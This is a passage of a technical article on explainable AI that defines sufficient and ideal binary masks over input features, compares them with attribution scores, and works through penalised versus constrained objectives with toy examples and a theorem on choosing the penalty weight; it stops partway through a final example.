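# Learning Sparse Binary Masks That Keep Only the Input Features a Prediction Needs

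## Explaining a prediction by the part of the input that is enough for it

Machine-learning models such as deep neural networks compute predictions using many numerical parameters, and inspecting those parameters seldom reveals why a model made a particular prediction. Explainable AI is the field that looks for such reasons. Much of it treats the trained model as a black box, a fixed function f whose output researchers observe as they vary its input. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) distinguish what such a function does from how it does it, and argue that rules relating inputs to outputs can explain what it does. Researchers use masks to try to find such rules.

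These explanations need an input made up of separate features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence, the table columns of a patient's record, or the time steps of a heart trace. For one input x and its prediction f(x), we can ask which features are enough for this output. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "truck". If it still outputs "truck" when plain grey covers everything except the cab, then the cab was enough.

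### Masks and sufficiency

A mask is a vector m with one entry per feature, where 1 keeps the feature and 0 replaces it. The masked input is

m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ r

where r holds the replacement values (zeros, averages, a blur or random draws, a choice that can change the answer) and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The same formula appears in *The Query Channel* (2026), which analyses methods that try out many random masks, and in the work of Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, who train a network to produce masks. Many methods also allow relaxed masks, with entries between 0 and 1. An entry of 0.5 turns a pixel into an even mix of its own colour and the replacement.

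For example, a made-up classifier outputs "positive" for a film review that contains "superb", or both "not" and "bad", and "negative" for any other review. The input is "superb cast, not bad at all", each word is a feature, and the replacement value is a blank. The mask (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives the masked input "superb cast" followed by four blanks.

The discrepancy D(m) measures how much the prediction on the masked input differs from the original prediction. If the prediction is only a label, D(m) is 0 when the label stays the same and 1 when it changes. A binary mask is sufficient if its discrepancy is zero, or at most some stated tolerance ε. For example, a mask that keeps "superb cast" is sufficient, but one that keeps only "cast" and "at all" is not. The mask that keeps everything is always sufficient but explains nothing, so the criterion for a good mask must also consider its size.

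A sufficient mask is subset-minimal if removing any kept feature, or any group of kept features, would make it insufficient. The mask that keeps "not bad" is subset-minimal, since either word alone gives "negative". The definition includes groups because removing one word can change a real network's prediction and removing a second can restore it. An ideal mask is a sufficient binary mask that keeps the fewest features, which here is the mask that keeps only "superb". An input may have several ideal masks. In "superb, simply superb", for example, keeping either occurrence of "superb" is enough.

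Terminology varies across papers, and "minimal" can mean two different things. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes "subset-minimal" explanations from "cardinally-minimal" ones, which correspond to ideal masks. The minimal sufficient pixel sets in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) are only subset-minimal. In *What made you do this?* (2018), Carter, Mueller and colleagues aim to find the smallest subset, but their written criterion is subset-minimality, and their procedure guarantees only that no single feature can be removed. They also accept any subset that keeps the model's output above a chosen threshold. For handwritten digits the threshold was a probability of 0.7, so a subset could qualify even if the output fell well below its original value.

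*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes a stricter notion of "enough", the abductive explanation, which comes from logic and formal verification. An abductive explanation is a subset-minimal set of feature values such that every input sharing those values gets the same prediction. A mask with one fixed r tests only one way of filling in the other features. If the made-up classifier also switched to "negative" whenever the input contained "dreadful", then "superb" among blanks would still come out positive, so the mask would be sufficient, but "superb" would no longer guarantee the label. Certifying the stricter property requires a mathematical description of the model, while checking the weaker one only requires running it.

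### How this differs from importance scores and from feature selection

The more familiar kind of explanation gives every feature a number. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as a vector that divides credit or blame for a prediction among the input features. Both kinds of explanation often come from removing features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 methods into one scheme, in which each method removes features, measures some behaviour of the model, and summarises the result as either a score for each feature or a selected set of features.

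The two summaries carry different information, as a small calculation shows. SHAP, a widely used scoring method, is based on the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much the output changes when a given feature is added, and averages that change over all possible orders. In the review above, adding "superb" changes the output from "negative" to "positive" unless "not" and "bad" have both been added already. This happens in four of the six possible orders of those three words, so with "positive" counted as 1 and "negative" as 0, "superb" scores 2/3. "Not" and "bad" score 1/6 each, and the other words score 0.

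A second classifier outputs "positive" only if it finds "superb" together with at least one of "not" and "bad". Adding "superb" now changes the output unless it is added first, so it again makes a difference in four of the six orders, and all the scores are the same as before. The scores therefore don't show that one word is enough for the first classifier while the second needs two.

Carter and colleagues found the same gap in real models. They trained recurrent networks to predict the ratings in beer reviews, found a sufficient subset of words for each positive prediction about aroma, and then kept the same number of top-ranked words from each of three scoring methods. These words often fell far short of the threshold. When they added more words in order of score until the threshold was met, the subsets became significantly larger than their own. Their method's advantage is partly expected,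 because its search directly optimises the sufficiency being tested. The result shows that a ranking is a poor guide to how many words are enough, but not that the scores were wrong.

Scores also have problems. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six scoring methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *The Explanation Game* (2025) reports cases in which SHAP scores give the most importance to features that are irrelevant to the prediction, and attributes this to the function SHAP averages over, not to the Shapley value itself. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives similar examples for regression, using models built to demonstrate the failure. These examples prove that scores can be misleading, but they do not establish how often this happens in ordinary use.

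A mask also loses information. In the review, the ideal mask gives "not" and "bad" a 0, the same as "at" and "all", even though "not" and "bad" together are a second reason for the label. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) criticizes one family of learned masks more generally because they show whether a feature is important, but not how important it is relative to the others. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) states that its masks identify features sufficient for the prediction and are not meant to recover every feature that contributed.

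Statisticians have long chosen small sets of features to serve a whole dataset rather than to explain a single prediction. A hospital that wants to stop ordering useless blood tests needs one list for all its patients, whereas a doctor who asks why the model flagged a particular patient needs a list specific to that patient. Ellinson and colleagues point out that the route to a diagnosis can differ from one patient to the next. The two problems are mathematically close, and Covert and colleagues note that the optimisation problems behind several masking methods become something like conventional feature selection if one replaces the single prediction with the average loss over the dataset.

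### A short history

In language processing, the idea began as erasure. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) deleted parts of a neural network's input or internal representations and measured the effect. Their basic measure was still a score for each word, equal to the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when that word was erased. On a standard set of film-review sentences, "greatest" scored 9.5 in a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains) and 0.7 in a plain recurrent network. Some words had negative scores, meaning the model did better without them.

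Scoring words one at a time misses their combined effects, so Li and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to look for the fewest words whose removal would change the decision. This set can differ in size from the smallest set of words that is enough to preserve the decision. Turning "superb cast, not bad at all" negative requires removing two words, "superb" and either "not" or "bad", while "superb" alone is enough to keep it positive.

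Fong and Vedaldi applied learned masks to images the following year and named two versions of the task. The "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the target class's score collapse, and the "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high. In both, gradient descent adjusts a relaxed mask to balance the model's score against the size of the region. Their illustrations came from the deletion game, with blur as the replacement and 300 optimisation steps per image. The masks picked out the face of a Pekinese dog and the upper half of a truck, which the paper describes as minimally sufficient parts. However, a deletion mask shows only that the score collapses without the region, not that the region is enough on its own.

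They also found a problem that has persisted with the method since. An optimiser that can set every pixel of the mask freely can produce a fine pattern that disrupts the network's prediction without hiding anything a person would recognise as the object. To counter this, they favoured smooth, coarse masks and jittered them at random during optimisation.

Carter and colleagues looked for features that preserve a prediction, using a method that works for any model. They objected that searching for features to omit invites these artefacts, and that its results still depend on the rest of the input. Each of their sufficient input subsets must support the decision alone, with average values everywhere else. Their procedure finds one subset by greedy elimination, masks it, and looks for another, until what remains no longer supports the decision. A single beer review can therefore yield three separate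 sets of words for one prediction. In the made-up review, the procedure would find both "superb" and "not bad", in an order that depends on how it breaks ties, so it recovers the reason that a single ideal mask leaves out. They also tested the subsets on models that predict which DNA sequences a protein will bind, trained on 422 datasets. The subsets matched the known binding patterns more closely than the other methods' selections did.

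Two 2019 papers on images changed how the mask is learned. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* fixes the mask's area and finds the mask of that area that gives the highest model output, then looks for the smallest area that reaches a set output level. This removes the need to weigh score against size. *NeuroMask*, by Alzantot, Widdicombe and colleagues, still uses a weighted sum, with penalties for changing the prediction, for the amount kept and for raggedness. The evidence for NeuroMask was a visual comparison on a handful of images.

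The version with an explicit count of kept features reached large language models in 2020. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to choose which words to keep in the input to BERT, an early large language model. They minimised the L0 "norm" of the mask, which is the number of non-zero entries, while keeping BERT's predictions within a set margin of the originals. They also criticised erasure itself for what they call hindsight bias, because a prediction that survives without a word does not prove that the model made no use of that word.

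Work from the last two years has changed the inputs and methods more than the aim. *SSplain* (2025) fits a sparse, smooth mask over the blood vessels in eye images to explain a classifier for an eye disease of premature infants. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) attaches a mask-producing module to a frozen image classifier and balances prediction against sparsity with a single weight λ. Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, mask a signal's frequency content over time instead of its raw samples. Their objective again has terms for sparsity and for the match between predictions on the original and masked inputs, plus penalties for roughness and for keeping regions with almost no signal. On two real datasets their masks were sparse and structured, but no method came first on every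 measure.

Ellinson and colleagues also use the two-term loss, but they train the predictor along with the masks, so the model they explain is not strictly a fixed black box. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) returns to the older pairing of sufficiency and necessity objectives for its time-series masks.

### Two kinds of black box

The term "black box" covers two different situations. Fong and Vedaldi use it for any function f, but their method computes gradients of f, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each entry of the mask. For a neural network, this normally requires access to the model's parameters. It also requires relaxing the mask so that its entries can vary continuously. Most of the learned masks above are computed this way.

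Other models can be reached only through an interface that accepts an input and returns an output. Carter and colleagues designed their method for this case, so it needs only the outputs. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) give a recent example with language models in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*. They shortened a 1,749-character worked example in a prompt using delta debugging, a software-testing technique that removes chunks, reruns the program and undoes any cut that changes the result. They kept a cut only if the model still gave logically equivalent answers to two test questions. Across six models and two settings of randomness, they could remove an average of 65% of the characters, with a range from 38% to 87%. These results cover only one worked example and one task, and even shorter versions may exist because the technique only ensures that no single remaining piece can be removed.

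Methods that only query the model can use masks of plain zeros and ones, but they need many model runs. In the search by Carter and colleagues, the number of model evaluations grows with the square of the number of features. Methods that average over random masks can also require many runs. Frehr and colleagues criticise one such method for time series because it needs many samples and often returns noisy maps.

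## The objective: match the prediction and keep few features

A mask that keeps more features can usually match the original prediction more closely, so anyone searching for a small mask has to decide how much discrepancy to accept. There are three common ways to write that decision down. With |m| for the number of features that a binary mask keeps, they are:

- the tolerance form: minimise |m| subject to D(m) ≤ ε
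- the budget form: minimise D(m) subject to |m| ≤ k
- the penalised form: minimise D(m) + λ·|m|

The tolerance form is just the definition of an ideal mask, written as an optimisation problem. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) turns it into an integer program, with one binary variable per feature, the sum of those variables as the quantity to minimise, and sufficiency as a constraint. (The sufficiency there is the stricter kind that abductive explanations require.)

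The budget form suits a reader who has time to look at only k features. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, define their ideal explanation this way and note that the tolerance form would also work. Solving the budget form for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, until the lowest discrepancy is within ε, also solves the tolerance form. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* uses this method with areas of an image, and Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, use it with fractions of a time series. The image experiments tried only six areas, from 5% to 80% of the picture, so the smallest area found is only as precise as that grid.

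The penalised form is convenient for gradient descent because it has no constraint to enforce. Any mask that minimises it also solves the other two forms for some k and ε. Suppose the minimiser keeps k features and has discrepancy ε. No mask with at most k features can have a discrepancy below ε, and no mask with a discrepancy of at most ε can keep fewer than k features, because either mask would have a lower total. However, some solutions of the tolerance and budget forms do not minimise the penalised form for any λ, as the worked example below shows.

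### What counts as the same prediction

All three forms depend on D, and each choice of D fails to capture something. If the model outputs a single number, squared error is the usual choice. A classifier outputs one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Kolek and colleagues list two options for classifiers: the squared change in the predicted class's raw score, or in its probability. The raw-score error can be misleadingly high or low. Adding 3 to every class's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but produces an error of 9. If the predicted class's score stays at 5 while another class's score rises from 2 to 7, the error is zero even though the label has changed.

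Using probabilities fixes the first problem but not the second. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 on the original input, and 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10 on the masked input. The squared error on the first class is zero, yet the model now predicts the second class.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions by summing p·log(p/q) over the classes, where p is the original probability and q is the probability on the masked input. Here it is about 0.18 with natural logarithms. That may be acceptable, since De Cao and colleagues allowed a divergence of up to 0.5 for sentiment classification and up to 1 for question answering. If the original model was certain of its answer, the probability of that answer can fall to 0.61 under a limit of 0.5 and to 0.37 under a limit of 1.

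For classifiers, Crabbé and van der Schaar use the cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the original prediction. The same masks therefore minimise both, but a tolerance chosen for one is wrong for the other. If the original prediction was 90% against 10%, the cross-entropy cannot fall below 0.33, even if the mask preserves the prediction exactly.

The simplest test is whether the predicted label stays the same. *DD-CAM* (2026) applies it to units inside an image model instead of input features, switching off groups of units and checking the predicted class each time. This test doesn't measure confidence, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.35 passes as long as no other class has a higher probability. A small change near the decision boundary can also count as total failure, such as a move from 0.51 to 0.49 in a two-class problem, where the KL divergence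 is only 0.0008. And because the result jumps between 0 and 1, it has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

Label agreement and squared error are equivalent when the output can only be 0 or 1. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) fills in the removed features at random and defines the discrepancy D as half the squared change in the output, averaged over the draws. With a 0-or-1 output, D is half the probability that the label changes, so requiring the label to stay the same in at least 95% of draws is the same as requiring D ≤ 0.025.

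Some criteria are one-sided, such as the score threshold that Carter and colleagues use. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, which maximises the score, keeping about 15% of a porcupine image produced a higher score than the whole image. A one-sided criterion treats this as a success, whereas squared error penalises the overshoot.

Which is better depends on what one wants to explain. If a model gives "superb cast, dull plot" a score of 0.7 and "superb" alone 0.95, then "superb" is enough to explain why the model called the review positive. It does not adequately explain why the score was only 0.7, since that also depends on "dull".

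The output that D compares matters as much as the formula for D. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) ran the same optimisation on the same images and changed only the output to preserve. Preserving the model's summary vector for the whole image gave compact masks of the object. Preserving the class probability gave masks of the parts that distinguish the class, and preserving the vectors for individual patches gave masks spread across the object. A mask therefore explains only the output it was optimised to preserve, and any report of the result should name that output.

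### A four-feature example

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how the three forms differ. Let

f(z) = 0.9·z1·z2 + 0.05·z3

with input x = (1, 1, 1, 1), replacement value 0 and squared error as D. The original prediction is 0.95. Features 1 and 2 matter a great deal, but only together. Feature 3 adds a little and feature 4 does nothing. The table gives the best mask of each size, written as the set of features it keeps, and its penalised cost at three values of λ.

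| Features kept | Best mask | Prediction | D | Cost at λ = 0.5 | Cost at λ = 0.1 | Cost at λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0.9025 | 0.9025 | 0.9025 | 0.9025 |
| 1 | {3} | 0.05 | 0.81 | 1.31 | 0.91 | 0.811 |
| 2 | {1,2} | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 1.0025 | 0.2025 | 0.0045 |
| 3 | {1,2,3} | 0.95 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| 4 | {1,2,3,4} | 0.95 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.004 |

The tolerance form can return any of the first four masks, depending on ε. It returns {1,2,3} with ε = 0, {1,2} with ε = 0.01, and {3} with a very loose tolerance of ε = 0.82. The budget form with k = 1 also returns {3}, even though feature 3 is not in the best pair, because neither feature 1 nor feature 2 improves the match on its own.

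The penalised form behaves differently. Going from no features to {1,2} lowers D by 0.90 and costs 2λ, so it pays when λ is below 0.45. Adding feature 3 lowers D by a further 0.0025, so it pays when λ is below 0.0025. This gives three ranges:

- λ above 0.45 selects the empty mask
- λ between 0.0025 and 0.45 selects {1,2}
- λ below 0.0025 (but above zero) selects {1,2,3}

No λ selects {3}. To beat the empty mask, {3} needs λ below 0.0925, and to beat {1,2} it needs λ above 0.8075.

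On a plot of D against the number of features kept, minimising D + λ·|m| amounts to raising a straight line of slope −λ from below until it touches a point. The line can only touch points on the lower convex hull, which is the path of a string stretched tightly underneath the points. Between zero and two features, the hull passes through D = 0.4525 at one feature. The best one-feature mask lies well above it, at 0.81, so no value of λ selects that mask.

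Missing {3} matters little here because that mask explains almost nothing, but missing a mask can matter more in other cases. A second made-up model, with the same input and replacement, is g(z) = 0.7·z1 + 0.05·z2 + 0.25·z3·z4. The lowest discrepancy is 0.09 for one feature ({1}), 0.0625 for two ({1,2}) and 0.0025 for three ({1,3,4}). With a tolerance of 0.07, the ideal mask is {1,2}. But the penalised form switches directly from {1} to {1,3,4} as λ falls past about 0.044, so someone who tries every λ and takes the smallest sufficient mask gets three features instead of two.

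This limitation is general, and Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give it in *Position* as one reason to avoid fixed penalties in deep learning. A weighted sum reaches only the best trade-offs that lie on the convex hull, while a constraint reaches all of them. In their example, the task is to minimise cos(x) between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The right answer lies strictly inside the interval. Minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x) gives π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 for every c above 1, which makes sin(x) far lower than necessary. They don't object to penalties for soft preferences, but their objection applies to a mask search with a firm definition of "the same prediction", because matching the prediction is then a requirement.

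### Setting the penalty weight

The simplest way to set λ is to run the search with many values and compare the masks. In the four-feature example, λ can vary by a factor of 180 without changing the answer, but in a real model nobody knows the range beforehand. In a related problem, training a neural network with half of its parameters set to zero, Ramirez and colleagues needed seven complete training runs to find a suitable penalty weight by bisection. Fitting one mask takes much less computation than training a network, but the search for λ may have to start again for the next input.

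Values of λ are also hard to transfer between studies. Kolek and colleagues used λ = 0.6 for masks over pixels, 3 for masks over another representation of images, and 50 and 30 for audio. In the image experiments, they multiplied the squared error by 100, so the equivalent λ for pixels without that factor would be 0.006.

For the mallet instrument, the audio masks were close to zero for both parts of the signal tested. Replacing everything with an artificial signal had barely changed the classifier's output, so keeping any of the original would have improved the match too little to offset the sparsity penalty. The researchers concluded that λ may need adjusting from input to input. A near-empty mask can also be correct, if the replacement alone already produces the prediction. Carter and colleagues treat this case separately, and their procedure returns no subset if the average input already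 reaches the threshold.

Trędowicz and colleagues instead use a single weight of 2.0 for every model and output. The weight multiplies a budget between 0 and 1 that caps the share of the image kept. When the preserved output is a probability, the squared error cannot exceed 1, so a mask with a budget above one half always has a higher loss than an almost empty one. When the preserved output is a long vector, the error has no such limit, and the same weight may be a much weaker penalty relative to the error. A fixed weight avoids tuning, but it doesn't hold the discrepancy at a fixed level.

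The alternative is to choose the tolerance and let the optimiser find the weight. De Cao and colleagues start from the tolerance form, counting kept words over the whole dataset and requiring the KL divergence to stay within ε for every input. Since they could not solve this directly, they replaced it with a Lagrangian, which for one input reads

max over μ ≥ 0, min over m, of |m| + μ·(D(m) − ε)

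The multiplier μ sets how many features one unit of discrepancy counts for, so it corresponds to 1/λ. (Their paper calls this multiplier λ, which is easy to confuse with the λ used here.) Training alternates between changing the mask to lower the whole expression at the current μ and adjusting μ, raising it if the discrepancy is above ε and lowering it if the discrepancy is below.

On the four-feature example with ε = 0.01, suppose that μ starts at zero and that an exact solver finds the best mask at each step. At first the best mask is empty. Its discrepancy exceeds the tolerance by 0.8925, so μ rises quickly. Once μ passes 1/0.45 ≈ 2.22, the best mask becomes {1,2}. Its discrepancy is 0.0075 below the tolerance, so μ falls, but 119 times more slowly than it rose. When μ drops below 2.22, the empty mask returns for a step and the cycle repeats. The procedure should therefore return the smallest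 sufficient mask found during the run, which may not be the last one. Adjusting μ this way avoids the sweep, but it still misses masks that are not on the hull. With ε = 0.82, for example, the ideal mask is {3}, but the procedure alternates between the empty mask and {1,2}.

Real training is more gradual. In a classification task with a required average probability, Ramirez and colleagues found that an adjusted multiplier hit the target for step sizes spanning orders of magnitude, while no fixed weight from the same range did. The adjusted multiplier also solved their cosine problem, but only with a damped update rule, and x in that problem can take values between the two extremes, which a binary mask cannot.

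The tolerance is meant to hold for each input, but the objective that De Cao and colleagues optimise uses one multiplier for the whole dataset, adjusted according to the total excess. This loosens the constraint further, because inputs well within the limit can offset others that exceed it. The discrepancy of each mask is therefore worth checking separately.

The same technique can enforce a budget. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) trains a text classifier together with its masks and uses a Lagrangian to reach a chosen selection rate, the share of words kept.

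### Kept features as a compressed description

Macdonald and colleagues connect the tolerance form to rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that studies lossy compression. Imagine a sender who knows the input and a receiver who does not. The sender transmits some of the features, and the receiver fills in the others at random and runs the model. The question is how many features the sender must transmit for the model's output to come back nearly right. The answer is the rate-distortion function,

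R(ε) = the smallest |m| for which D(m) ≤ ε

In the four-feature example, where the fill-in value is zero, R(ε) is a step function. It equals 3 for tolerances below 0.0025, 2 from there up to 0.81, 1 up to 0.9025, and 0 beyond that. The full function is more informative than any single mask because it shows that the second feature accounts for nearly all of the reduction in error, lowering it from 0.81 to 0.0025.

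The analogy with compression is inexact in three ways. A JPEG file should look like the original picture, but here only the model's output has to match, so the kept pixels may not form a recognizable image. The rate counts features instead of bits, so a predictable pixel adds as much to it as an unpredictable one. The receiver also gets to see which features the sender chose, and the rate doesn't count this information, although it can carry information about the answer.

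The best achievable curve in the classical theory is also convex, so it has no gaps like the one that hides {3}. It is convex because someone compressing a long stream can use one code for half of it and another for the rest. A single binary mask for a single prediction doesn't allow this mixing, but a random mask does. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the empty mask and {1,2} keeps one feature on average and gives an average discrepancy of 0.4525, which is exactly on the string.

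The rate depends on what counts as a feature. Kolek and colleagues masked images both by pixel and by wavelet coefficient. Wavelet coefficients describe an image as a sum of small patterns at various positions and scales. The wavelet masks reached a lower discrepancy while keeping a smaller share of the coefficients, as expected, since wavelets compress natural images well. Using wavelets also changes which explanations have a low rate, because a large region takes fewer coefficients when it is blurred than when it is shown in fine detail.

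## When the minimiser is the ideal mask

Crabbé and van der Schaar base their loss on two properties of an ideal mask. An ideal mask preserves the features behind the prediction, so one term penalises any shift in the prediction. It also discards everything else, so another term pushes the mask towards keeping only a chosen share of the inputs. This reasoning shows that an ideal mask has a low loss, but not that the mask with the lowest loss is ideal, which anyone running the optimiser needs to know.

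For the penalised form D(m) + λ·|m| over binary masks, the missing step has a short proof that also gives the exact range of λ for which the claim is true.

### The theorem and its proof

With zero tolerance, a mask is sufficient only if D(m) = 0. Let k* be the number of features in an ideal mask, and let D_j be the lowest discrepancy among masks that keep exactly j features. D_j is above zero for every j below k*, because otherwise a mask smaller than the ideal one would be sufficient.

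The claim is that, for positive λ, the minimisers of D(m) + λ·|m| are exactly the ideal masks if and only if

λ < D_j / (k* − j) for every j smaller than k*

An ideal mask costs λk*, because its discrepancy is zero. Every mask that is not ideal falls into one of three groups:

- Larger sufficient masks also have zero discrepancy, but they pay for more features. They cost more than λk* for any positive λ.
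- Insufficient masks with k* features or more pay at least λk* for their features, plus a positive discrepancy. They also cost more than λk*.
- Masks with j features, where j is smaller than k*, cost at least D_j + λj. This is more than λk* exactly when D_j > λ(k* − j), which is the stated condition.

If the condition holds for every j, the ideal masks all have the same objective value and every other mask has a higher one, so the minimisers are exactly the ideal masks. If it fails for some j, the best mask of that size has an objective value no higher than an ideal mask's, so the minimisers cannot be exactly the ideal masks.

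A mask can keep more features than an ideal one and still be insufficient, because adding a feature can break sufficiency. In the review "good, not dull", a classifier might output "positive" for "good" alone and "negative" for "good" and "not" together. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a stronger property, calling a set "super sufficient" if it stays sufficient whatever features one adds to it. The proof above doesn't need that property, because it doesn't assume that more features give a better match.

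The claim excludes λ = 0 because all sufficient masks then tie, including the one that keeps every feature. If the replacement values alone give the original prediction, k* is 0 and any positive λ works, because there are no smaller masks to rule out.

### How small λ has to be

In the four-feature example, f(z) = 0.9·z1·z2 + 0.05·z3, the ideal mask at zero tolerance is {1,2,3}, so k* is 3. There are three smaller sizes to check:

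| Features kept, j | Lowest discrepancy, D_j | 3 − j | Limit on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9025 | 3 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.0025 |

The smallest limit is 0.0025, which agrees with the range found earlier by comparing objective values directly. It comes from feature 3, the weakest of the features that matter.

A cruder bound on λ requires only k* and δ, the smallest non-zero discrepancy of any mask. Each D_j in the condition is at least δ, and each k* − j is at most k*, so every limit is at least δ/k*. Any positive λ with λk* < δ therefore works. In the example this gives λ < 0.0025/3 ≈ 0.00083, about a third of the true limit. If k* is unknown, the total number of features can replace it, which gives 0.0025/4 ≈ 0.00063.

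When D only checks whether the label stays the same, the crude bound is exact. Every insufficient mask then has a discrepancy of 1, so the limits are 1/(k* − j), and the smallest is 1/k*, at j = 0. When λ is below 1/k*, the minimiser is an ideal mask, and above 1/k* the only minimiser is the empty mask, so raising λ never gives a smaller approximate explanation. For a photograph with 50,000 pixels, any positive λ below 1/50,000 is safe, whatever the classifier.

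For other choices of D, the limits are unknown before the search, since finding every D_j would already solve the problem. The theorem is still useful because any global minimiser with zero discrepancy for some positive λ must be ideal, as a smaller sufficient mask would have a lower objective value. One can therefore keep halving λ until the minimiser's discrepancy reaches zero. This must eventually happen because D_j is positive for each of the finitely many j below k*.

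The closest published result is from statistics. In *On optimal solutions of the constrained $\ell_0$ regularization and its penalty problem*, Zhang and Li (2016) study linear regression with as few non-zero coefficients as possible. They prove that if an exact fit exists, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions once the weight on the misfit passes some threshold. (They weight the misfit instead of the count, so a large weight corresponds to a small λ here.) Their coefficients can take any value, while a mask entry is 0 or 1, but the comparison of each size with its lowest misfit is the same.

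They also prove that the set of solutions changes only at a limited number of critical weights, and that its size moves in one direction. The second fact carries over to masks with a two-line argument. Suppose m is a minimiser at λ and m′ is a minimiser at a larger value λ′. Then

D(m) + λ|m| ≤ D(m′) + λ|m′|
D(m′) + λ′|m′| ≤ D(m) + λ′|m|

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives (λ′ − λ)|m′| ≤ (λ′ − λ)|m|, so m′ keeps no more features than m. Raising λ therefore never enlarges the mask, so it makes sense to search for λ by bisection.

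### When some discrepancy is acceptable

Zero tolerance is often too strict for a model with a continuous output. A neural network usually reacts at least slightly to nearly every pixel, so matching its output exactly may take nearly the whole image. With a tolerance ε, let k be the size of an ideal mask, meaning the smallest size whose lowest discrepancy is at most ε. An ideal mask now has some discrepancy of its own, so larger masks can undercut it by matching the prediction more closely. This puts a lower limit on λ as well as an upper one:

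- λ < (D_j − D_k) / (k − j) for every j smaller than k
- λ > (D_k − D_j) / (j − k) for every j larger than k

Both lines come from requiring D_k + λk < D_j + λj. Every minimiser is an ideal mask exactly when a positive λ meets all of these conditions.

With ε = 0.01 in the four-feature example, the ideal mask is {1,2}. It is the minimiser when λ is between 0.0025 and 0.45, the range found earlier. The mask {1,2,3} sets the lower limit, and the empty mask sets the upper limit. Making λ as small as possible is the safe choice at zero tolerance, but here it gives {1,2,3}.

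No λ works when the lower limit is at or above the upper one. This happens to {3} at ε = 0.82 and to any other ideal mask above the lower convex hull described earlier. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper about software for weighing several objectives, gives the standard terms "supported" for a trade-off that some weighted sum can reach and "unsupported" for one that none can.

Zhang and Li work through a case with made-up numbers in which the lowest misfits for 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 non-zero coefficients are 0, 0.25, 0.5, about 1.17 and 1.5. With λ as used here, the penalised problem selects four coefficients when λ is below 0.25, two when it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and none when it is above 0.5. It selects three only when λ is exactly 0.25, where three ties with two and four, and it never selects one. If the misfit tolerance were 1.2, the sparsest solution within tolerance would have one coefficient,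 so no value of λ would find it.

A tolerance also allows ideal masks that can never be minimisers of the penalised form. Suppose two masks each keep one feature, their discrepancies are 0.005 and 0.008, and the tolerance is 0.01. Both are ideal, but only the mask with discrepancy 0.005 can be a minimiser.

Zhang and Li prove that a change to the misfit term removes these problems in regression. The term should be zero for any misfit within the tolerance and positive beyond it. For masks, the simplest version replaces D(m) with

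max(D(m) − ε, 0)

Every mask within the tolerance now has an adjusted discrepancy of zero, so the zero-tolerance theorem applies unchanged. The lower limit on λ disappears, and the upper limit becomes the smallest value of (D_j − ε)/(k − j) over sizes j below k. In the four-feature example with ε = 0.01, any positive λ below about 0.446 returns {1,2}. With ε = 0.82, any positive λ below 0.0825 returns {3}, a mask that no λ could return before. In the other made-up model, g(z) = 0.7·z1 + 0.05·z2 + 0.25·z3·z4, a tolerance of 0.07 makes {1,2} ideal, and any positive λ below 0.02 now returns it.

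The clipped term differs from the constraint term in De Cao and colleagues' Lagrangian, μ·(D(m) − ε), which becomes negative when the discrepancy is below the tolerance. In their version, matching the prediction more closely than required still lowers the objective, whereas with clipping it doesn't. However, the upper limit on λ can be tiny with clipping if a smaller mask only just misses the tolerance. The slope of the clipped term also jumps at ε. Zhang and Li suggest squaring the excess, and prove that the slope then changes smoothly in their regression problem.

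### What fails without the theorem's conditions

The theorem covers binary masks only. If entries can take values in between, the masked input can contain values that occur neither in the original input nor in the replacement, and the model may respond to those. Consider

h(z) = 4·z1·(1 − z1) + z2·z3

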